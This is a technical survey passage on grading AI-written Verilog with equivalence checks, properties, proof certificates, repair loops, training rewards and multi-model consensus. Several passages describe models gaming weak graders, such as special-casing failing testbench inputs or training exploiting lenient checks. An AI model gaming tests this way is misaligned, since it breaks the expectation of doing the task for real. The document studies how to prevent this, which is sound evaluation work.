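Another approach is to score a candidate by how many of the reference's properties it shares. A property is a statement about a circuit's behaviour that a formal tool can prove, such as "after a reset, `count` is 0". *Will AI mess my RTL?* (Homs, Palomar and colleagues, 2026) presents SVApshot, in which a language model writes properties for a trusted design and a formal tool tests them on it. If a property fails, the model gets up to five attempts to correct it. The proved properties form a snapshot of the design, and if one fails after a later edit, the behaviour has changed.

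In one trial, an AI coding agent restructured a module that chooses between two sources of memory requests. A property required the output to follow one source when only that source had a request and the module was idle. The new version violated this property because the agent had confused two of the module's states.

Homs and colleagues propose grading AI-written designs by the number of properties that pass, but they haven't tested this. Their results suggest that the score would depend heavily on which model wrote the properties. They measured how much of each design its proved properties checked. For one multiplier, this was 98.9% with properties from GPT-4.1 mini and 1.8% with properties from a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters. Coverage also varied by design, and with GPT-4.1 mini it ranged from 39.3% for a unit that translates memory addresses to 100% for an arithmetic unit.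 The number of properties is a poor guide to their quality, since three proved properties covered 93.9% of a circuit that counts the 1s in a number, while 96 covered only 52.8% of another unit.

Some properties also refer to signals inside the reference. These work well when the candidate is a small edit of the reference, but a candidate written from scratch may not have those signals. A property can also pass because the candidate does nothing. For example, "Whenever `valid` is 1, `data` is correct" is true of a circuit that never sets `valid` to 1.

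Homs and colleagues argue that properties are more exhaustive than a simple equivalence check, but this can't be true of behaviour at the outputs if the check is a complete proof, because every property of the reference's inputs and outputs then holds for the candidate too. The advantage of properties is that a failure identifies which behaviour is wrong, while a counterexample from an equivalence check may take some work to interpret.

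### Partial credit for whole projects

RTL-BenchLS gives partial credit in larger units. When a model has to write a complete project, Wang and colleagues score it by the share of checks it passes. Each check is either a testbench or an equivalence check on an important submodule.

This score has the most practical meaning of the three, since an engineer can reuse a submodule that has passed its equivalence check. But if a project has four submodule checks and one testbench for the whole system, a candidate with four correct submodules and faulty wiring between them scores 80% even though it doesn't work. Equivalence checks on submodules also assume that the candidate divides the project the same way as the reference.

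None of these measures should replace the share of fully correct designs. They are most useful beside it, for comparing models that rarely succeed.

### Bugs in equivalence checkers

All of these scores depend on the tools giving correct verdicts. Pardalos and colleagues tested equivalence checkers with Equifuzz, a program that generates random inputs for them, and found 16 bugs in three major commercial tools. Nine of the bugs led a tool to report designs as equal when they were not. Six of these involved valid programs, and the other three involved programs that the tool should have rejected.

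The tools compare RTL with a program written in C, C++ or SystemC, a C++ library for describing hardware. Most graders of AI-written Verilog compare RTL with RTL, so the findings apply more directly to systems such as *FormalRTL* (2026), which checks AI-written RTL against software reference models.

Equifuzz generates a SystemC program that takes no inputs, runs it, and writes a circuit that always outputs the program's result. The checker should find the two equal. If it reports a difference, its counterexample shows the wrong value it computed for the program. Pardalos and colleagues then put that value into the circuit and ran the checker again. A checker that computed 1 + 1 as 5, for example, would now wrongly prove that the program was equal to a circuit that outputs 5. In one real case, the program returned the floating-point number 1, which is 3FF0000000000000 in hexadecimal. The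 checker accepted a circuit that returned the integer 1, which has a different bit pattern.

Each bug required a combination of two or three operations, such as a conversion between two number formats, so tests of one feature at a time would have missed them. Licence terms prevented the team from naming the tools. The vendors had confirmed 12 of the bugs by publication and, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), have since fixed bugs that Equifuzz found.

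Many of these bugs involve SystemC number types, which an RTL-to-RTL checker never reads, so the count is weak evidence of how many bugs such a checker has. Public evidence on commercial RTL tools is limited. *Bottom-Up Generation of Verilog Designs for Testing EDA Tools* (2025) describes ChiGen, a generator of random Verilog that Cadence uses to test Jasper, but the results of those tests are classified.

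More is public about bugs in Yosys, which many graders use. ChiGen's designs caused 754 crashes in a version of Yosys built to detect memory errors, though many of these may have the same cause. A crash usually leaves the grader without a verdict rather than producing a false one. Synthesis errors are more dangerous because graders often run Yosys synthesis steps on both designs before comparing them. If a faulty step changes both in the same way, it can remove the difference that the check should find. *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs* (2025) reports 15 bugs across Yosys and two commercial synthesis tools, nine of which the developers confirmed as new.

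### Cross-checking with a second tool

A second check helps only if it doesn't repeat the first tool's mistake. An earlier version of the checker in *Translation Validation of SystemVerilog-to-SystemC RTL Conversion by Reading the Generated C++* approved two wrong conversions. One design added two 8-bit numbers and halved the result. With both inputs at 255, the RTL dropped the carry and returned 127, while the C++ kept it and returned 255. The checker interpreted the C++ using SystemVerilog's rules, so it found no difference. A better solver would have reached the same wrong verdict. The developer found the error by compiling and simulating the C++.

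For this reason, the second tool should ideally have its own program for reading the code as well as its own solver. EquivFusion can run the same comparison through different solvers and formats. Zhu and colleagues compared two sorting designs using three such combinations, which took between 46 and 56 seconds and all found the designs equal. This checks the solvers well, but all three runs depended on the same reading of the source files. A stronger cross-check would use separate tools, such as Yosys and JasperGold, which RTL-BenchLS supports.

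Running two formal tools on every candidate may take too much compute. A grader can instead use the second tool to recheck a random sample, and simulate every candidate that the first tool accepts. If a design passes the equivalence check but fails the testbench, at least one part of the grading system needs attention.

### Proofs that another program can check

A SAT solver can show that a formula has a solution by giving one. When it reports that there is none, it can instead write a certificate, a list of reasoning steps for a separate program to check. Philipp gives an example with four clauses:

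1. x ∨ y
2. x ∨ ¬y
3. ¬x ∨ y
4. ¬x ∨ ¬y

Step 5 of the certificate adds the clause x and cites clauses 1 and 2 as the reason. To check this, the program assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then requires y to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so x must be true. Step 6 cites clauses 5, 3 and 4. Clause 5 makes x true, and clause 3 then makes y true, which makes clause 4 false. No values of x and y therefore satisfy all four clauses of the formula.

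*Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced this format, called LRAT. Because each step lists the clauses it uses, the checking program doesn't have to search for them and can be small enough for researchers to prove it correct. Many solvers write a simpler format without these references, and another tool adds them afterwards. The solver CaDiCaL can write LRAT directly. *Happy Ending* (2024), a computer-assisted proof in geometry, used this feature to check the solver's proof while the solver was still running, which added little time.

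The program that checks the certificate must be reliable too. Philipp found errors in three widely used checking programs that nobody had proved correct. One accepted a false proof that (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ y) has no solution, although setting y to true satisfies both clauses. Another read −010 as −8 because it took the leading zero to mean base 8.

Even a valid certificate covers only the formula that the solver received. Philipp describes a solver, Sundance, that ignored commands to discard parts of its input and then produced a correct proof about the wrong problem. Similarly, if an equivalence checker misreads a Verilog file or leaves an output out of the miter, a certificate for the resulting formula won't reveal the mistake.

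Designs with registers need a certificate for the whole argument over time, which may combine many SAT results. *Stratified Certification for k-Induction* (2022) turns a k-induction proof into a new circuit that another program can verify with six SAT checks and one check of the circuit's structure. However, according to *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling*, the existing method for certifying k-induction doesn't cover proofs that forbid repeated states, such as those from the `-tempinduct` mode in Yosys. That paper's checker produces an invariant as its certificate instead. When the paper appeared in July 2026, its authors knew of no other dedicated equivalence checker that produced certificates, so most graders still have to rely on cross-checks.

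## Using verdicts to repair, train and select

An equivalence check can also help to improve a design or the model that wrote it. A model can use a counterexample to see where its design goes wrong and try to repair it. In training, the verdict can serve as a reward. If there is no reference design, a grader can compare candidates with one another and keep those that agree.

### Turning a counterexample into feedback

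A raw counterexample lists the value of every input and register at each time step, and most of these values are irrelevant to the error. A useful repair prompt contains the code, the relevant inputs, and the expected and actual values of the output that differs. For the faulty decade counter, one line can summarize the counterexample: "After a reset and ten enabled ticks, `count` should be 0 but is 10."

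A fixed testbench can provide the same kind of feedback, but a model can pass it by treating each failing input as a special case. Such a patch fails an equivalence check because the solver finds another input on which the designs differ.

In an early attempt from 2024, *LLM Challenges Fixing Verilog Testbenches*, Zakharov, Rabiei Kashanaki and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo try to correct faulty combinational designs using feedback from a Yosys equivalence check against the correct version. The best configurations passed 6 of 17 tests. Some repairs broke parts that had worked, so the team added a filter to catch regressions and stopped listing outputs that were already correct. Feedback helped considerably on certain problems but slightly lowered performance in eight trials. The model stayed too close to its previous code and kept returning similar wrong designs.

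GPT-3.5-turbo is very weak by current standards, but newer models can get stuck too. After several failures, a repair loop can start from a new draft or pass the design to a stronger model.

A counterexample can come from an error in the RTL, a gap in the specification or a faulty property. The system in *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* classifies each counterexample by cause before attempting a repair. It checks the RTL against properties that a language model derived from the specification, so it needs no reference design.

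With DeepSeek-V4, one round of this repair raised pass@1 from 12.2% to 18.1% on 38 tasks from the OR1200 processor. When the system first added the properties' requirements to the specification, repair raised pass@1 from 29.3% to 40.2%. On nine tasks from a floating-point unit, repair made no difference with the original specification but raised pass@1 from 11.1% to 22.2% with the extended one. Counterexamples seem to help more when the specification already includes what the design should do.

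This system avoids a side effect of repair against a reference, where each counterexample gives the model part of the reference's behaviour, possibly including details that the specification leaves open. A benchmark that returns counterexamples should therefore report repaired designs separately from first attempts. This applies to FormalEval, published in 2025, if a grader uses it for repair, since Zheng and colleagues report that its sequential check returns either a proof or a counterexample.

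### Comparing a C function with clocked hardware

Engineers often write a C or C++ program that defines what a circuit should compute before anyone writes the RTL. The program can then serve as the reference, but it has no clock, and a C function returns its result at once. Here is a function that computes the difference between two numbers, with a two-stage circuit for the same job:

```c
unsigned char absdiff(unsigned char a, unsigned char b) {
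  return a > b ? a - b : b - a;
}
```

```verilog
module absdiff (input clk, input [7:0] a, b, output reg [7:0] y);
  reg [7:0] ab, ba;
  always @(posedge clk) begin
    ab <= a - b;
    ba <= b - a;
    y  <= (a > b) ? ab : ba;
  end
endmodule
```

The checker translates the function into logic, much as it would a combinational circuit, and makes one copy of the hardware's logic for each cycle, as in a bounded check. A short program called a harness gives the function and the hardware the same `a` and `b`, runs the hardware for two cycles and requires `y` to equal the function's result.

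The circuit above has a bug. It subtracts in one cycle and compares in the next, when `a` and `b` may already hold the next pair of numbers. If the inputs are 5 and 3, then 1 and 4 in the next cycle, the first result is 254 instead of 2. A harness that holds the inputs steady until the result arrives will miss the bug. Holding them steady is correct only if the specification guarantees that the inputs will not change during that time.

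The example also shows that shortening a counterexample risks removing the second pair of inputs, which the model needs even though that pair belongs to the next calculation.

Circuits that reuse earlier results need more preparation. In *A Case Study on Formal Equivalence Verification*, Raia, Rigano and colleagues (2025) used Cadence's C-to-RTL checker on three STMicroelectronics signal-processing circuits that engineers had designed and already simulated. One circuit multiplies numbers and can add the product to an earlier result. The C function couldn't store that result, so the team added inputs to the function and set the checker to assume these equalled the previous outputs.

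The final proof for this circuit took 99 seconds at 32 bits. It covers only the control logic and feedback, because the team replaced the floating-point units with simpler fixed-point models. At an earlier stage, two of the 13 operations remained undetermined after about 12 hours, even at 8 bits.

The check of a tone generator's two-tone mode ran for 48 hours without a result. It finished in 33 minutes once the team had the tool prove intermediate values equal and use those results in the main proof. For a circuit that adjusts a receiver's gain, two of the five modes were still undetermined after 48 hours, but the check found two mismatches in rare overflow cases that simulation had missed.

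Raia and colleagues estimate that a formal check took one week per circuit to prepare, compared with six weeks for a simulation environment. They stress that the engineer must know the design well enough to choose the techniques. The tools can also be wrong. Pardalos and colleagues found false proofs in commercial C-to-RTL checkers.

### FormalRTL

*FormalRTL* uses language models for most of this work. It takes a C program and a written specification and produces RTL that has passed a C-to-RTL check in hw-cbmc, an academic tool.

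1. A C compiler analyses which functions call which others. GPT-4.1 then writes a separate specification for each function.
2. GPT-5 writes a hardware module for each function, starting with those that depend on no others. It receives the C function and the verified RTL of every module that the new one uses. It also writes the harness, including the number of clock cycles to wait if the module has registers.
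3. hw-cbmc compares the module with its C function.
4. If the code has a syntax error, one program finds the faulty lines and shows them with their surroundings. If the designs differ, another reduces the counterexample to the function and signals involved. GPT-4.1 then proposes a patch. After five failed repairs GPT-5 takes over, and after 20 the attempt counts as a failure.

The team tested the system on 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, using C code from the Berkeley SoftFloat library as the reference. They also tested it on arithmetic for HiFloat8, an 8-bit format used in Huawei's Ascend chips, and wrote those reference programs themselves. The largest design, the 16-bit adder, averaged 1,130 lines of RTL.

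Each module had 20 attempts. This table gives some of the results, with line counts that include submodules:

| Module | Lines | Passed at once (%) | Passed within 20 repairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit adder, top module | 1,130 | 65 | 100 |
| Adding magnitudes, 16-bit | 576 | 35 | 85 |
| Subtracting magnitudes, 16-bit | 700 | 5 | 95 |
| 16-bit multiplier | 566 | 15 | 95 |
| HiFloat8 adder | 818 | 70 | 100 |
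| HiFloat8 adder with registers | 982 | 20 | 70 |
| HiFloat8 multiplier | 684 | 95 | 100 |
| HiFloat8 multiplier with registers | 757 | 60 | 80 |

Of the 23 modules in the full results, 15 reached a 100% success rate after repair. Top modules passed on the first attempt more often than the modules below them, because the difficult parts were already complete and verified. The 100% for the 16-bit adder therefore covers only its last step. The adder also needs the two magnitude modules, and the paper's formula, which multiplies the success rates of all the parts, gives the complete adder a success rate of about 81%.

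Registers made the task much harder. For the HiFloat8 adder, adding a timing requirement reduced the final success rate from 100% to 70%.

Two experiments test whether the planning and the counterexamples matter. In one, the models received the C program as plain text and had to write and repair the whole design at once. This took fewer repairs on a small rounding circuit, but never produced a correct 16-bit adder within 30 repairs. The other removed parts of the feedback for a single HiFloat8 module:

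| Feedback | Passed (%) | Average repairs, all attempts | Average repairs, successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 95 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| Full counterexample, not shortened | 90 | 9.6 | 6.2 |
| No help in locating syntax errors | 80 | 14.2 | 7.7 |
| No counterexample guidance | 55 | 21.3 | 6.0 |

The paper's averages count each failed attempt as 40 repairs, twice the limit. The last column removes this penalty. Successful attempts needed almost as few repairs without counterexamples as with them, so counterexamples helped mainly by preventing failures. With 20 attempts, the drop from 95% to 55% is unlikely to be chance, but the difference between 95% and 90% is a single attempt.

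The harness is the weakest part of the guarantee. If the harness GPT-5 writes omits an output comparison or holds inputs steady when they may change, hw-cbmc can pass a faulty module. *FormalRTL* relies on worked examples in the prompt to prevent such mistakes. Anyone using its results should also test each harness with mutants or have an engineer read it, which is much less work than reading the RTL.

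The verified designs are larger and slower than those of engineers:

| Design | Area, FormalRTL | Area, engineer | Delay, FormalRTL | Delay, engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiFloat8 multiplier | 1,015 µm² | 743 µm² | 3.29 ns | 1.78 ns |
| 16-bit multiplier | 1,629 µm² | 1,343 µm² | 3.54 ns | 2.50 ns |

The HiFloat8 multiplier takes up 37% more area and is 85% slower. For the 16-bit multiplier, the figures are 21% and 42%. An equivalence check can't detect these differences because it compares only what the circuits compute.

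A correct but slow design can serve as the reference for a faster one. *ARES* (2026) uses AI agents to optimise existing RTL. It compares every new version with the original in simulation on 10,000 random inputs and uses JasperGold to prove the two equivalent at RTL. It checks the final netlist only with the simulation, so an error introduced in synthesis could go undetected.

### Equivalence verdicts as a training reward

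Repair corrects one design, while reinforcement learning changes the model. The model writes several designs for the same prompt, a grader gives each a reward, and training makes the better ones more likely. A common method compares each reward Rᵢ with the others in its group:

advantage of design i = (Rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model writes six designs and only one is correct. With rewards of 1 and 0, the correct design has an advantage of 2.24 and each of the others has −0.45. If a weak testbench also passes one wrong design, that design and the correct one each have an advantage of 1.41, so training encourages them equally. A complete equivalence check would prevent this.

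Few published systems use a formal equivalence check. The clearest example is *EARL* (Shi and Gao, 2025), which trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B with staged rewards. A design that doesn't compile gets no reward. One that compiles gets more the better its module name and ports match the specification. The equivalence checker EQY then compares the design with a reference. Designs that pass get the highest reward, and near misses get slightly less.

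The trained model reached a pass@5 of 68.9% on RTLLM, compared with 54.2% for the best earlier model trained by reinforcement learning. Its pass@1 on the harder part of VerilogEval was 49.6%. Both benchmarks use simulation to grade designs. Shi and Gao varied the learning algorithm and the choice of tokens to train on, but didn't train a second model with a testbench reward for comparison, so the gain can't be attributed to the equivalence check.

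The references may also contain errors. GPT-4 wrote the training problems, the reference code and the testbenches, and Shi and Gao kept a problem if its code compiled, passed its testbench and passed a check by another language model. An error that the testbench missed would remain in the reference, and the equivalence check would then reward designs that reproduced it.

Some other systems use simulation. *ChipSeek* (2025) and *VeriReason* (2025) use testbenches, while *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025) and *QiMeng-SALV* (2025) simulate each candidate alongside reference code. *Reward-Weighted On-Policy Distillation with an Open Property-Equivalence Verifier for NL-to-SVA Generation* (2026) uses an equivalence verifier in training, but it compares assertions, not designs.

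| System | What decides whether a design is right | How training uses the result |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and Gao | Equivalence check in EQY | Highest reward for a pass, slightly less for a near miss |
| *ChipSeek* | Testbench | Reward only if every test passes, plus rewards for power, delay and area |
| *VeriReason* | Testbench with at least 100 test inputs | Reward based on the test results |
| *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* | Automatic testbench that compares the design with the original code | Filters the training data, then supplies the reward |
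| *QiMeng-SALV* | Random inputs, with each output signal compared separately | Pairs of better and worse examples |

The comparison in *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* is a simulation on chosen inputs, so it can miss rare errors. The paper nevertheless calls it "equivalence checking", and *FormalRTL* describes it as feedback from an equivalence checking tool.

An equivalence check gives a stricter reward than a testbench, but not always a fairer one. If the prompt doesn't specify a reset style, the check penalizes every design that uses a different style from the reference. In the VeriThoughts audit, most mismatches came from faulty questions, and the mismatching answers were good training material. A testbench would reward those answers if it didn't test the detail the prompt left open.

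A testbench or an equivalence check gives one verdict for the whole design, which doesn't show the model which line was wrong. *QiMeng-SALV* reduces this problem by comparing signals separately, and an equivalence check could do the same for each output. Shi and Gao instead trained only on the 20% of tokens in each design where the model's predictions were least certain. These tended to be words such as `if` and `posedge`, which determine when and under what conditions something happens.

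Equivalence rewards may be rare because the checks require too much computation. *AutoC2V* (2026), which trains a model to translate C++ into Verilog, treats even synthesising every generated design as too computationally demanding. Instead, it gives no reward to designs that fail a functional check and uses a trained predictor to estimate the quality of the rest. Shi and Gao don't report how long their equivalence checks took.

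The commercial checks in *NoTB* give a rough idea of how long checking takes. A typical task took 16 minutes for at most 190 comparisons, or about 5 seconds each if the tool ran them one at a time. At that rate, checking a batch of 128 designs would take more than 10 minutes. Running the checks in parallel shortens the wait, but a single difficult multiplier can delay the whole training step unless the grader sets a time limit.

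Shi and Gao also don't explain how they treat proofs that exceed a limit. Suppose two of six designs are correct, but the tool proves only one before time runs out. If the design with the unfinished proof gets a reward of 0, its advantage is −0.45, the same as for a wrong design. Over many training steps, the model would learn to copy the structure of the reference and avoid correct designs that are hard to prove. Leaving designs with unfinished proofs out of the group avoids this. A grader could also simulate them and give a smaller reward to those that pass.

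False passes are also more serious in training, because training searches for whatever earns a high reward, while a benchmark only checks a fixed set of answers. If a reference has no reset and its outputs stay undefined, a lenient check may reward almost any design. Self-checks and mutants are therefore at least as important before a training run as they are for a benchmark.

### Selecting a design without a reference

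Repair and training usually need a reference to compare the design with. When none exists, *NoTB* checks whether designs from different language models agree. For this paper, researchers at Columbia University had GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen 3 Coder, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write five designs for each of 78 CVDP tasks. JasperGold then compared the designs in pairs and grouped only those it proved equivalent for all input sequences, so an inconclusive result never joined two groups.

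For each task, the system selects the largest group and counts how many of the four model families contributed to it. This count measures confidence better than group size does, since five equivalent designs from one model may all repeat the same mistake. A model fine-tuned or distilled from another counts as part of the same family.

The team excluded eight tasks, mostly because Yosys couldn't process the design or too few candidates were usable. They judged the selected groups on the other 70 with CVDP's own testbenches. Separating their cumulative results by the exact number of families gives:

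| Families in the largest group | Tasks | Right | Share right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | 18 | 95 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 50 |
| 2 | 11 | 9 | 82 |
| 1 | 36 | 15 | 42 |

Accepting a design only when all four families agree therefore yields designs for 27% of the tasks, and 94.7% of those designs are correct (95% confidence interval 75% to 99%). Designs with full agreement are clearly more reliable than the rest, but the middle rows contain too few tasks to show that reliability rises with each additional family that agrees.

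The researchers also grouped the same designs by simulation. Of the groups containing designs from all four families, only 43% were right when Claude wrote the testbenches, compared with 84% when Gemini or GPT wrote them. In one task, a 64b/66b encoder for data transmission, simulation grouped 4 faulty designs with 16 correct ones because Claude's testbench never produced an input that separated them.

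A formal check does not depend on who wrote the testbench. Its advantage over the best testbenches is less certain, because the difference between 84% and 95% is only about two tasks in 19.

Asking a language model to judge each design was no better. Gemini accepted 29% of the wrong designs. Qwen accepted only 1% of them, but also accepted only 6% of the correct ones.

Generating all the designs cost $14.93, of which Claude accounted for $12.29. The 13,133 formal comparisons needed no further language-model calls, but they did require a JasperGold licence, which isn't included in the $14.93. With one design from each model instead of five, a typical task took 1 minute instead of 16, but full agreement covered only 14% of the tasks. Most of the improvement from generating more designs came from the first three per model.

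### When the models share a mistake

JasperGold proves that the designs in a group behave identically, but not that they behave correctly. Their agreement is weaker evidence of correctness if different models often make the same mistake.

Suppose four models each write one design and each is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over ten possible wrong behaviours, all four will be right on 13% of tasks and will agree on the same wrong behaviour on about 1 task in 40,000. Unanimous agreement would then be almost perfect evidence that a design is correct. But if 2% of tasks lead all four models to the same mistake, about 14% of the unanimous answers will be wrong.

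The hidden overflow logic in RTL-BenchLS is one such trap, and both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell into it. Under the usual rule for addition, overflow occurs only when both inputs have the same sign. If four models applied this rule to subtraction, they would all miss the overflow in 100 − (−100), whose result of 200 doesn't fit in a signed 8-bit number. A formal tool would correctly prove the four designs equivalent. A gap in the specification can have the same effect if every model fills it with the conventional choice and the customer wanted something else.

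*NoTB* reports one wrong design among its 19 unanimous selections but doesn't describe the error. In another experiment, the researchers removed Qwen's designs and required the other three families to agree, and all of the roughly 20 selections were right. If the wrong group had been the largest by a wide margin, it would still have been selected with three families, so Qwen's designs probably either made it slightly larger than a competing group or connected designs that the tool hadn't otherwise proved equal. A grader could therefore also require the largest group to have a clear lead over the second-largest.

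The count of 18 correct selections is also uncertain because it depends on CVDP's testbenches, which passed some faulty designs in the *ChipArc* study. If all four models made the same error and the testbench missed it, the selection would count as correct.

Disagreement among designs may also be useful, because it can point to a gap in the specification. For five difficult RTLLM tasks, *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* reports 4 to 9 different behaviours among ten designs for each task. Adding explicit requirements to the specifications reduced this to between 1 and 3. After one round of repair, all ten designs for each task behaved alike in simulation and passed the official tests.

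Khosh Solat, Hassan and colleagues (2026) proposed studying this with Yosys on an ordinary laptop. They had compared 1,248 generated designs for 110 problems, but had not yet tested whether adding a missing sentence to a specification repairs the failure. They had also dropped 26 problems because the circuits had registers but no reset, which left the check without a defined starting state.

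## Why hardware suits grading against a reference, and where that ends

Graders of AI-written software mostly rely on tests, even when they have a correct program to compare it with. Circuits are easier to compare by proof, partly because of how hardware works and partly because chip makers have long paid for the tools, though some of these advantages are smaller than they seem.

### A finite number of states

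A synthesizable design, one that a synthesis tool can translate into gates, has a fixed number of register bits, so it has finitely many states. Two designs with n and m register bits have at most 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ joint states. A shortest path to a difference never visits the same joint state twice, so if a bounded check over 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ cycles finds no difference, none exists. Equivalence is therefore decidable, meaning that some procedure always ends with the right answer.

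No such procedure exists for general programs. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. For any program P, we can write one program that runs P, discards its output and then prints 0, and another that just prints 0. These two are equivalent exactly if P stops, so a general equivalence checker would do what Turing proved impossible. *EquiBench* (2025), which tests language models on 2,400 pairs of programs in Python, C, CUDA and assembly, includes equivalence questions of this undecidable kind.

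But a decidable problem can still be far too large to solve by visiting states one at a time. A design with 1,000 one-bit registers has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰¹, and comparing two such designs involves about 10⁶⁰² joint states. A computer that had visited a billion billion states per second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10³⁵. Even a basic 32-bit RISC-V processor has 992 bits in its 31 general-purpose registers alone.

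### How hard the problem is in theory

*Retiming and Resynthesis* (Jiang and Brayton, 2006) describes how hard the two main forms of equivalence checking are. For combinational logic, the problem is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in the class coNP, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case. A single input is enough to show that two circuits differ, and running both circuits on it confirms the difference quickly, but there may be no comparably short evidence that two circuits are equal.

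For sequential designs, the problem is PSPACE-complete. A checker can solve it with modest memory but may need an enormous amount of time. To find out whether a machine can get from one state to another within 2ᵏ steps, the checker tries every possible state as a midpoint and checks the two halves, each limited to 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps, one after the other in the same memory. For a joint machine with 2,000 register bits, this takes about 2,000 levels, with one 2,000-bit midpoint stored at each. The stored midpoints fit into half a megabyte, but trying every possible midpoint would take longer than any computer could run.

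Sequential equivalence checking is harder partly because a counterexample can be extremely long. If a 1,000-bit counter goes wrong only at its last value, the shortest input sequence that exposes the error lasts about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ clock ticks.

Both results describe the worst case, and industrial designs are often much easier. In *Combinational Techniques for Sequential Equivalence Checking*, Savoj, Berthelot and colleagues proved that a sequential check reduces to a combinational one under certain conditions, and applied this to clock gating. Jiang and Brayton studied designs that a tool has changed by moving registers and rewriting the logic between them. If the tool records every step, a checker can verify the steps one at a time, and the problem is only coNP-complete. Without the record, the problem is as hard as comparing two arbitrary designs.

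A language model that writes a design from a description leaves no such record. The grader therefore has to solve the harder form of the problem, which it can do mainly because most benchmark modules are small.

### Exact interfaces

Every port of a Verilog module has a fixed width in bits, and every output has a value in each clock cycle. Two designs can therefore count as equal when their outputs have the same bits in every cycle, whereas for software someone often has to decide first what counts as equal.

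*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) compares GPU kernels, the small programs that do most of the computation in AI models on graphics processors. An optimised kernel almost never matches its reference bit for bit, because it adds floating-point numbers in a different order and rounds differently. But the specification of a hardware floating-point unit includes the rounding, so a checker can require every bit to match, as FormalRTL did for its 16-bit adder.

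An exact interface settles the format of the answer but not which answer is right, so it doesn't help with a vague specification.

### No heap, no recursion, no unbounded loops

A synthesis tool has to turn every line of a design into a fixed amount of hardware. A Verilog `for` loop that runs eight times becomes eight copies of the same logic, so the number of iterations must be fixed in advance. Memories have a declared size. Unlike a program, a design can't allocate more memory while it runs or recurse to a depth that depends on the data. These restrictions let a checker translate one clock cycle of any synthesizable design into a finite formula.

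Hardware still has loops, but they run over clock cycles, as in a divider that subtracts once per cycle until the remainder is small enough. Proving such a circuit correct for all time usually takes an invariant. In hardware the invariant concerns a fixed set of bits, so a method such as IC3 can search for it automatically, though it may not find one before time runs out. A software invariant may have to describe numbers or data structures of unlimited size.

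Even a short program can need an awkward invariant. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, asked language models about two versions of a program that draws the Mandelbrot set one pixel at a time. One version resets its variables x and y after each pixel, and the other resets them just before the next. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly answered that the versions were equivalent, but its argument assumed that x and y always had the same values in both versions at the top of the outer loop. The values can differ between pixels, and in one run x was 0 in the first version and 5 in the second.

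A valid proof needed an invariant with three cases: before the first pixel, between pixels, and after the last pixel. Opus found it once it had to write the proof in a machine-checkable format. Across 200 equivalent pairs and five models, the checker accepted 56.4% of proofs without feedback and 80% when the models could use its error reports. The two strongest models exceeded 97%, so finding invariants for small programs is no longer a serious obstacle for them.

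### The same job in Python

Consider an ordinary Python function that computes an average:

```python
def mean(values):
    total = 0
    for v in values:
        total += v
    return total / len(values)
```

Suppose a candidate replaces the loop with Python's built-in `sum`. The Python list can have any length, so there is no limit on the number of possible inputs or loop iterations, whereas a checker for a circuit that averages four 8-bit numbers has 32 input bits to consider and can cover them all with one formula. The list's elements can be integers of any size, fractions or objects with their own rules for addition, and an empty list produces an error. The two versions can also disagree on ordinary decimals. For ten copies of 0.1, the loop's total is 0.9999999999999999, while `sum`, which has compensated for rounding errors since Python 3.12, returns 1.0. Most programmers would accept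 either. Before a tool could prove anything, a grader would have to fix the list's length, the type of its elements and the permitted error, all of which the circuit's ports and specification already define.

A C function that averages an array of exactly four bytes would be nearly as easy to check as the circuit.

### Decades of paid-for tools

Chip makers pay for proof tools because a mistake in silicon costs far more to correct than one in most software, which the vendor can patch. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2024 industry survey in which the average chip project had more than 14 verification engineers at its peak and about 12 design engineers, who themselves spent about half their time on verification. Feng and Abraham note that an equivalence check typically has to pass before the next phase of a project can begin, so tool vendors have had strong reasons to make the check reliable.

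Even with good tools, most chips aren't right the first time. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* surveyed 604 people, 320 of whom worked on chips and the rest on FPGAs. Siemens EDA announced in September 2026 that only 5% of the chip group reported success with their first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024. Logic and functional errors were still a major reason for remaking a chip, but respondents also blamed firmware, power, clocking and timing.

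The survey doesn't establish why the success rate fell, and it doesn't measure equivalence checking separately. But industry uses equivalence checking mainly to confirm that a netlist matches its RTL, and the check can pass even when the RTL is wrong. The tools' long record with netlists is only partial evidence of how well they handle candidates that a language model wrote from scratch.

### A supply of references

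Open repositories give graders many designs to use as references. Tiny Tapeout starts two to five new manufacturing runs a year, and Ghorab and colleagues plan to add the designs from each run to NotSoTiny. But contributors often resubmit an old design with small changes or reuse its modules. In the first release, 42% of the initial tasks were near-duplicates of others.

The supply of reference designs is the weakest of hardware's advantages. Most hardware designs are valuable company secrets, as Collini and colleagues point out, and far more software is open. Hardware does, however, offer convenient units of comparison. A module has declared ports, so a script can remove it from a project, prompt a model to rewrite it and compare the two versions without running the rest of the chip.

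### Re-creating a design and inventing one

Grading against a reference assumes that someone has already designed the circuit. In a NotSoTiny task, a model has to write a module that an engineer finished before the chip went to the factory. A high score shows that the model can recover known behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the model could design something new.

Memorization may explain part of that recovery. Ghorab and colleagues measured how predictable the reference designs were to 11 language models released in the second half of 2024. They left out large modules so that the NotSoTiny references would be similar in length to RTLLM's. The RTLLM references were consistently more predictable, which suggests that more of them were in the models' training data.

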